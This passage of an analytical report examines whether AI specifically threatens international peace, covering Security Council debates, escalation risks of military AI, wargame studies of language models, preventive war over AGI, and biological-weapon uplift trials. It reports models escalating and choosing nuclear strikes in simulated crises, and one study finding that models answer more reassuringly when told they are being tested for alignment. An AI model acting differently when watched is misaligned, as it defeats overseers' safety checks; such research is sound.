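Sullivan starts from this exception and argues that military AI is abnormal. Armed forces compete with rivals, so they have a reason to adopt AI before they know how well it works. Taxpayers and civilians in war zones suffer much of the harm from mistakes. Secrecy hides from outsiders failures that a court or a customer would soon notice in civilian life. This explains well why armies may adopt AI faster than hospitals do, but most of the explanation concerns armies rather than AI. The same pressures would apply to a new missile or radar system, and Sullivan himself calls the abnormality "institutional as much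 as technical". He connects AI closely to war without showing that the danger comes from AI's own features.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the "normal technology" view much more broadly. It argues that advanced AI will spread quickly once it exists and that there are no strict speed limits on its progress. It also doubts that people can make such systems safe through control alone, without alignment, which means giving them aims that match human intentions. Much of this disagreement is about future systems. But if the paper is right about control, the idea that the user decides whether AI does harm is wrong for those systems.

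### The case for a specific link

At the July 2023 meeting, Jack Clark of Anthropic traced the threats from AI to its potential for misuse and its unpredictability. He added that AI was fragile because so few companies were developing it.

Clark used "misuse" to mean that useful abilities come with dangerous ones. A system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make biological weapons. This is consistent with Polyanskiy's view that the danger comes from the user.

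Unpredictability does not fit that view so well. Clark compared AI developers to people who build engines "without understanding the science of combustion". After a system's release, users find uses its developers had not foreseen, and it may have subtle faults that nobody found during development. Even a careful user with good intentions could cause harm with it.

He also asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that is getting cheaper and more capable. He said anyone with enough money and data could now easily create an "artificial expert" in a given field. Some of the worst weapons require knowledge that few people have, and if AI can replace those people, the shortage of experts no longer offers much protection.

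In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres pointed to other features of AI as reasons why it would be hard to govern. He said that powerful models were already widely available to the public, that the private sector's leading role had few parallels in other strategic technologies, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material and chemical or biological agents, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". These features are weaker as reasons to think that AI threatens peace, since many harmless things are also hard to govern.

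Clark's worry about a few companies is compatible with Guterres's worry about wide availability because they apply to different stages. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, so few companies can do it. Once a company releases a model, many people can use it, and if the company publishes the model's files, they can copy it too. Governments therefore have few developers to supervise before release and very many users afterwards.

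Albania's ambassador made the most direct claim that day that AI is distinct, saying there was "something fundamentally different" about it. He pointed to its rate of progress and the range of its possible uses, and noted that even its designers often do not fully understand how it arrives at its outputs.

A later paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), makes a narrower and more testable claim, limited to lethal autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. According to the paper, these weapons bring new risks of unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weaker human oversight. The paper defines the weapons by how they behave, so a simple automatic gun would not count just because its maker advertised it as AI. The paper largely avoids Polyanskiy's objection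 because it makes no claim about AI in general.

### What AI shares with older technologies

Other technologies share many of these properties. The table roughly compares AI with nuclear material, aircraft and computers that run ordinary, rule-based software.

| Property | Nuclear material | Aircraft | Ordinary computers | Peculiar to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
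| Few developers | Yes | Yes, for large aircraft | Yes, for advanced chips | No |
| Crosses borders with little trace | No, inspectors can measure it | No, radar can usually track them | Yes, as software | No |
| Acts faster than people can react | Only in an explosion | Rarely, but shortens warning of attack | Yes | No, but AI extends it to new tasks |
| Replaces scarce experts | No, needs them | No, needs them | Partly, one task at a time | Partly |
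| Experts cannot explain its behaviour | No | Rarely | Rarely, though faults are common | Largely |
| Chooses its own steps | No | Autopilots do, within narrow limits | Only within written rules | Largely |

Guterres is right that AI models are harder to trace than nuclear material, but so is the harmful software that people have sent across borders for decades. It is also not unusual for only a few organizations to develop a technology. This may even make the technology easier to control, because governments know whom to regulate.

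Speed is a more complicated case. Computers could react faster than people long before modern AI, for example in trading shares. AI can now also quickly do some things that used to need human judgment, such as deciding whether a vehicle in a video is a tank. The danger comes from leaving such a judgment to a machine when nobody has time to check it, not from speed alone.

The replacement of experts is also a matter of degree. Textbooks and search engines, which LeCun compared with AI in 2024, also spread specialist knowledge. But an AI system might answer follow-up questions or find the mistake in a reader's experiment, which a book cannot do. Only tests can show how much this helps someone who wants to build a weapon.

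Opacity is a stronger candidate for a specific link between AI and war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes machine learning as just another way of programming computers, which do not differ much in principle from those used since the Second World War. But it adds that people generally cannot understand the internal operations of advanced systems. After an air crash, investigators can often find the part that failed and have it replaced in every aircraft of the same type. Programmers can often find and fix a faulty line of code in a similar way, but a system that has learned from data may have no such line.

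Opacity is not unique to AI, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This was fairly safe because a tablet has a limited range of effects and a person decides when to take it. An opaque system is more worrying when it also chooses what to do.

Independent action also has precedents. A landmine kills without any further human decision, and harmful computer programs have spread well beyond their creators' plans since the 1980s. Horowitz contrasts an explosive on a tripwire, which reacts mechanically, with an autonomous system, which has some freedom in how it pursues a goal. An autonomous system can act in situations its designers never considered. The OpenAI agents that Delangue described to the Council had this kind of freedom.

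None of this requires AI to be truly intelligent. At the 2023 meeting, Yi Zeng said that current AI systems only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, so people could not trust them as responsible agents. If he was right, their lack of understanding makes it more dangerous to let them act independently.

The best argument for treating AI as different from other technologies is that an AI system can be both opaque and able to act independently. A commander may be unable to predict what such a system will do in a new situation, and investigators may be unable to explain its actions afterwards. Nuclear material and aircraft do not pose this problem, and ordinary computers pose it to a much lesser degree.

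### Three tests for a specific link

A danger can depend on a property of AI even if other technologies share that property, so requiring one unique to AI would be too strict. Small arms work in much the same way as hunting rifles, and the Security Council still treats the illicit trade in small arms as a threat.

Three tests can separate links specific to AI from risks common to technology in general. They work only for one path at a time, such as a drone that selects its own targets or a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, because "AI" covers too much for a single answer. The tests do not come from the UN Charter or from the speakers or scholars above, and the Council has not adopted them.

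1. Does the path end in armed conflict, or in harm of like gravity across borders?
2. Does it depend on a property of AI?
3. Do existing rules on the weapon or the user leave it unaddressed?

The test of gravity removes many serious problems from the list. Biased hiring software and job losses can ruin people's lives, but they do not usually lead to war or mass harm in other countries. An AI-run attack that shut down hospitals in another country could pass if many people died. Disinformation is harder to place. A campaign would pass if someone could trace an outbreak of violence to it, but not if it only made politics more bitter.

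A danger passes the test of dependence if replacing the AI with skilled people or ordinary software on a similar budget would reduce it. If the danger would stay about the same, it is a generic technological risk, and Polyanskiy's point about users is correct for that case. A single forged video that a film studio could have made fails the test. Thousands of forgeries, each adapted to its viewer, might pass, because people could hardly produce them at the same price. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank because the landscape differs from its training data passes more clearly.

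Polyanskiy named two UN groups that were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology, but their talks do not fill a gap in existing rules until they produce obligations. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons however a state designs them, so a government that used AI to develop one would be violating it. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers without instructions is a more difficult case, because rules about attackers usually apply to attacks that somebody ordered or intended, and here perhaps nobody did.

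A path that passes the tests of gravity and dependence is a specific link. The test of existing rules then affects what the Council might usefully do. The Council would mainly help enforce good rules where they exist, and there is a stronger case for something new where they are missing. A path that fails the test of dependence can still involve a threat to the peace, but AI is incidental to it. If a militia uses a chatbot to translate its propaganda, for example, the Council may have good reason to worry about the militia.

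## Does military AI make war more likely or harder to stop?

AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, lead them to trust bad advice, or let automated forces provoke each other. It could also expose hidden nuclear weapons, make force easier to use, or frighten a government into attacking a rival that seems about to pull ahead. It also has some plausible benefits, such as earlier warning of an attack, more accurate strikes and better monitoring of ceasefires. Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated crises, which researchers can repeat thousands of times. Real wars are harder to study because armies keep the details secret.

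### Less time, and too much trust in machines

If an army uses AI to find targets and draft orders in minutes instead of hours, a rival that fears losing its forces before it can respond will want to automate too. Eventually the person who has to approve an attack becomes the slowest part of the process on both sides, and both have a reason to rush that approval or remove it. In a nuclear crisis there is already little time, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour.

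Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If software confirms or rules out a missile launch in two minutes instead of ten, a president has eight more minutes to think or telephone the other side. A 2022 article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, described how machine learning might improve early-warning systems. But a commander who expects the enemy to strike at any moment will probably use the time saved to strike sooner.

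People may also trust a machine too much. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American jet as threats, and nobody corrected the errors before the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen.

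Both sides of the argument can use the Petrov case. It shows the value of a sceptical human, but a better warning system would not have raised the false alarm. Modern AI might be that better system, although it would have to recognise a nuclear missile attack without any real examples to train on.

The same problem could arise with advice. Armies are considering large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as assistants for planning and analysis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that officials might come to carry out an AI adviser's proposals with little thought, which would in effect put it in charge. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making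 Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). That promise does not remove the danger, because a president could keep it and still choose from a list of options that a language model wrote.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. This is compatible with the worry about advice, since people who start a war may have had bad advice from AI.

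### Automated forces that provoke each other

Two automated systems could escalate a conflict even if each worked as its designers intended. For example, a patrol drone might turn towards a border, and the other side's air defences might lock their radar onto it. The drone's software treats the radar as a sign of attack and calls for support, which the air defences treat as an attack. The sequence could be over before an officer on either side had understood it.

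Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up in little more than half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. Two hostile armies have no shared mechanism like this, though they could agree on rules for keeping their machines apart.

Machines also have advantages. They do not panic or want revenge, and a commander can order them to hold fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. This is a good argument for simple systems with known rules, but a weaker one for opaque systems that have learned from data, especially when two of them confront each other.

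Automation could also make a war harder to stop. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. A weapon that works without a radio link, so that the enemy cannot jam it, may be just as hard to reach with an order to stop.

On the other hand, AI could help keep a ceasefire by searching satellite images, drone footage and sound recordings for violations. If both sides trust the monitor, they have less reason to retaliate over rumours. But monitoring only helps if the parties want the ceasefire to last. International observers in eastern Ukraine used drones and cameras for years and recorded a great many violations, but this did not prevent Russia's invasion in 2022.

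### What models do in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. They invented eight countries, put a copy of the same language model in charge of each, and let them act for 14 turns. On every turn a country could choose among 27 types of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, in three starting situations: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

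All five models escalated at first, even without an initial conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose them in about 0.2% of their actions. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

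*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much more elaborate game and three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of them played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

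In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for battlefield use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a game where it anticipated a first strike by its opponent. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but Payne's rule for accidents, which occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, changed it to all-out war.

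The models were also bad at backing down. None ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which varied in size. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of choices. After one player took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

One of Payne's results bears on the worry about shrinking decision time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. A deadline in a game also differs from a shortage of time in a crisis. In the games with deadlines, it was clear when play would end and that GPT-5.2 was going to lose, while a real leader with ten minutes to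 decide may not know whether there is an attack.

### Are the models more warlike than people?

Payne had no human players, so his experiment cannot answer this. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with older models. In its war game, 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia played 48 teams of advisers to the American president. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. On the second move, a new AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams.

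GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated teams were more inclined than the human ones to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Payne describes the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which is stronger than these mixed results support.

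The models imitated disagreement poorly, which may matter more for actual use. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An army that rehearsed a crisis with such a tool could miss the arguments a real cabinet would have.

### How much depends on the question

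In the largest of these experiments, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country in the main role and adding sentences about the danger. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the project jointly with Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies building AI decision systems for the American military. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model.

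Jensen and colleagues' figure is far lower than Payne's 95% partly because it counts single answers, while Payne's counts games in which either player used a nuclear weapon at least once. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Payne's game, in which hostility built up over many turns, the instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk, and one side had to win.

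Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When they asked a model the same question about escalation five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The researchers do not call this a bias, since real countries also have different nuclear doctrines.

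The language a model is prompted in or reasons in can also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game. In the version where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to write its reasoning in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The opponent in this game has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, launching always wins, and the prompt does not mention civilians. Touchent was therefore testing whether a model raises moral objections without being asked,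 not whether nuclear deterrence would restrain it.

A model may also behave better when its prompt says that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's rating went down. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before he added the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 of them afterward.

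Chupilkin's result is a problem for any defence ministry that wants to check a model before using it, because the model may give more reassuring answers in an openly announced safety test than it would in service. He does not claim that the models were deceiving him.

### What a game without stakes can show

Experiments like these are good at finding a model's faults without a real war. They can show that a model answers the same question differently on different days, or never proposes a concession. An army should know this before it buys the model.

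These simulations are much less useful for estimating how often such a model would contribute to a war. The researchers choose the situation and the possible actions, while real officials can usually do something else, such as ask for more information or consult an ally. A model that takes the task for a game may play to win, and no one dies if it launches nuclear weapons. Human players in wargames don't face real consequences either, so comparing models with experts is fairer than comparing them with history. There is also very little history to compare with, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war.

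The experiments also give the models a role they do not have. As Payne writes, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic test would measure whether officials with an AI adviser decide differently from officials without one, and Jensen and colleagues recommend such research.

Low rates of nuclear use in a questionnaire are not evidence that the models are safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

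### Hidden missiles and cheaper attacks

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on mobile launchers, and several countries hide others in submarines. If AI could combine satellite images, radio signals and drone footage well enough to track all of a country's missiles, an enemy might hope to destroy them in a single strike. A country that feared this might disperse its missiles early in a crisis, let more officers authorise a launch, or fire before it lost the chance, even if the tracking did not work.

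The War on the Rocks article describes how machine learning could let unmanned aircraft search larger and more dangerous areas than existing reconnaissance does. But an attacker would have to find nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, because a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The defender can also use decoys, which may fool image recognition. Better surveillance could even reassure a country by showing that a rival's launchers had not moved. The argument for a first strike is therefore plausible for countries with small arsenals on land, but much weaker for those with submarines at sea.

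A more ordinary danger is that military AI makes force easier to use. A government that can send machines instead of pilots risks fewer of its own people, and so faces less opposition at home. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that warfare would probably shift over the next several decades towards swarms of cooperating drones. If he is right, one operator could eventually do the work of many, which would make attacks easier still.

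Nuclear weapons may add to this temptation. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* draws on the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued in the 1950s that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. Countries confident that nobody will risk a nuclear war may feel free to fight small wars, and cheap drones are well suited to those.

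Yet losing a machine is also easier to tolerate than losing a person. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew.

More accurate weapons have a similarly mixed effect. They may kill fewer bystanders per strike, which gives the other side fewer deaths to avenge. But leaders may approve more strikes if they think each one will kill few bystanders. If a new weapon halved the deaths per strike and an army then launched three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half.

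### Fear of a rival's lead

AI could cause a war before anyone used it as a weapon, if a government attacked to stop a rival from developing it. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their reasoning has four steps:

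1. The first country to build superintelligence could gain an advantage that even nuclear-armed rivals could not offset.
2. Those rivals would see this coming and regard it as a threat to their survival.
3. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, for example with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres.
4. Because every government can foresee this, none will dare to make a bid for dominance.

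The authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They present MAIM as a way to keep the peace. But if rivals would resort to sabotage and the threat of it would not stop the race, a conflict over AI is to be expected.

Critics have mainly attacked the analogy with nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but the work that leads to superintelligence may look like any other work in a data centre. A government might miss it, or bomb a harmless project by mistake. And while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, sabotage has to come before the danger is certain.

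*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising way to slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. But it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If companies protected their data centres well against hackers and other saboteurs, the only deterrent left would be the threat of a missile attack, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Better computer security, which almost everyone wants for other reasons, would then make war more likely.

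In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, and that the right measures could turn it into stable deterrence. This is a fair answer to people who accuse them of recommending attacks, but it does not show that governments could tell in time which projects to worry about.

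Other writers accept the danger but want different remedies. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, no matter who leads it or how fast it happens. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's laboratory.

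The most important uncertainty is how large an advantage artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give a country. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors. If a country with AGI still could not stop its rival's submarines, the rival would have little reason to risk a war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions make preventive war more likely in general.

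Nuclear history, the closest precedent for attacks on a rival's AI programme, is only partly reassuring. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet leaders did in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Governments have attacked countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and have been much more careful with stronger ones. The two countries most likely to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage between them therefore seems more likely than open attack, though sabotage could still lead to open attack.

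### AI in recent wars

In a report republished by Global Issues as *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the UN's news service says AI is "already assisting in targeting", a phrase that covers several quite different uses.

Some systems help select targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. If the officers' account is accurate, it is the clearest wartime example of people approving a machine's suggestions with almost no checking. In 2023 the head of the American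 software company Palantir said its products were responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Other systems guide a weapon to a target that a person has already chosen. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drone radio links, so manufacturers have added software that keeps a drone on course after the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This supports the claim that AI makes strikes more accurate, but it does not show that fewer civilians die, since that also depends on whether the pilot chose the right target.

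Public evidence about AI that drafts plans is scarcer. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Defense Department was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. According to The Wall Street Journal, the American military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The newspaper also reported that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the strikes on Iran that began in late February. These reports do not make clear how much Claude's answers changed what commanders did. The use against Iran also shows how easily one model can move from drafting plans to selecting targets.

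None of these reports traces the start of a war, or its spread to another country, to an AI system. Lavender comes closest to a case of AI making a war more intense, because a longer list of targets allows more strikes. But the same officers told +972 that the army had also accepted many more civilian deaths per strike than in earlier wars. Commanders made that decision, and it could have led to heavy bombing even without Lavender. To trace escalation to AI, an investigator would have to show that officers would have acted with more restraint without the system, and would need records that armies rarely release.

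### The tests applied

The table applies the tests of gravity, dependence on AI and existing rules to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Could it lead to war or similar harm? | Does it depend on AI? | Do existing rules leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | Yes, above all in a nuclear crisis | Partly, because missiles had already shortened the time | Largely, since promises of human control set no minimum time |
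| Too much trust in machines | Yes | Yes, where nobody can check the machine's reasons | Partly, because commanders remain responsible under the laws of war |
| Automated forces provoking each other | Yes, though no known war began this way | Yes, where the systems learn their behaviour | Largely, because nobody may have ordered the attack |
| Tracking of nuclear forces | Yes | Partly, because sensors also matter | Largely |
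| Cheaper force | Yes | Only slightly, except for swarms | No, the UN Charter bans aggression with any weapon |
| Fear of a rival's lead | Yes | Yes, if the forecasts about AI are right | Partly, because the Charter bans an attack but covert sabotage is less clear |

Of the ways military AI could make war more likely, making force less risky to use depends least on AI itself. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, and its owner can send it across a border without AI. On this point, the Russian view that the danger lies with the user is largely correct.

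The strongest argument for a link between war and AI in particular is that automated forces could provoke each other. Skilled soldiers in the same position would also make mistakes, but their commanders could usually question them and order them to stop. Commanders cannot do either with systems that learn from data and act faster than people can follow. But of the possible links, this one has the least evidence from actual wars, so the case for it rests on how such systems work and on incidents outside war.

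Too much trust in machines is less clearly a threat distinct to AI, because officers trusted faulty equipment long before modern AI, as the Patriot case shows. It still qualifies because a language model can generate a persuasive justification for a bad recommendation, which a radar screen cannot. The reports from Gaza, if accurate, suggest that such trust has already led to deaths in a war that began for other reasons.

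Fear of a rival's lead links AI specifically to war only if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, or if governments believe it can. Bombing another country's data centre would normally already violate the UN Charter, so a new prohibition would add little. But governments have no agreed way to show a nervous rival that an AI project is not a bid for dominance, and a rule or an inspection could help with that.

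## Does AI give states and small groups new means of mass harm?

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, several speakers were more worried about terrorists, criminals and hostile governments than about armies. According to the UN Security Council record, Cleverly worried about weapons of mass destruction, and Guterres warned that attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. France stressed cheap, mass-produced propaganda above all. The Council was still discussing such threats on 11 September 2026, when it met on terrorism, including militants' use of AI and drones. Global Issues reported that members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks partly over its wording on technology.

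The evidence for these dangers is very uneven. Researchers have run a good experiment on biological weapons, but there are hardly any real cases. AI has helped in real cyberattacks, though these have killed few people, if any. AI-made falsehoods are common in wars, but it is hard to find one that mattered much.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the added ability to do harm that AI gives a person, compared with the tools they already had. If a chatbot correctly explains how a disease spreads, but a library book has an equally good explanation, the uplift is zero. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who attempt a task with AI to people who attempt the same task without it. A model's score on a biology exam is a poor substitute, because a beginner may not know what to ask the model or notice when it is wrong.

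Uplift can also mean saved effort. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a dangerous project needs. Someone who would have succeeded anyway might succeed a year earlier, or with two helpers instead of ten.

Even a small increase in the chance of success could matter if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 people tried to make a dangerous pathogen and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If AI raised that chance by 40%, the expected number of successes would rise from 1 to 1.4, which would be alarming if each success caused a pandemic. The actual number of people who try is probably far smaller, and nobody knows their chances.

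### Biological and chemical weapons

The worry that AI could replace scarce experts applies most clearly to biological weapons, because most people with the training to make them have no wish to. At the September 2026 Council meeting, Amodei warned that AI could enable "bioterrorists to create biological weapons", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported.

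Before modern AI, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money, laboratories and trained scientists. It did carry out a chemical attack in 1995, releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killing more than a dozen people. A sceptic can conclude from the cult's failure that making biological weapons takes much more than information. Someone more worried can reply that the cult lacked good advice when its experiments went wrong.

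*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI can supply that advice. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly split them into a group of 77 who could use leading language models and the internet, and a group of 76 who could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

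Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, much higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

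Some of the smaller results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, once they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

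The popularity of YouTube suggests that the results may have been weak because laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, offers another explanation, based on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It examines a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate in the practical step from 21% to 41%.

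Bad advice may therefore have stopped many people before their lack of manual skill could. That makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone through a screen to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift. They may be right, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

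### What developers report

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Uplift to well-resourced actors is compatible with the Hong trial, because a well-funded team with trained biologists can notice mistakes that a beginner would miss.

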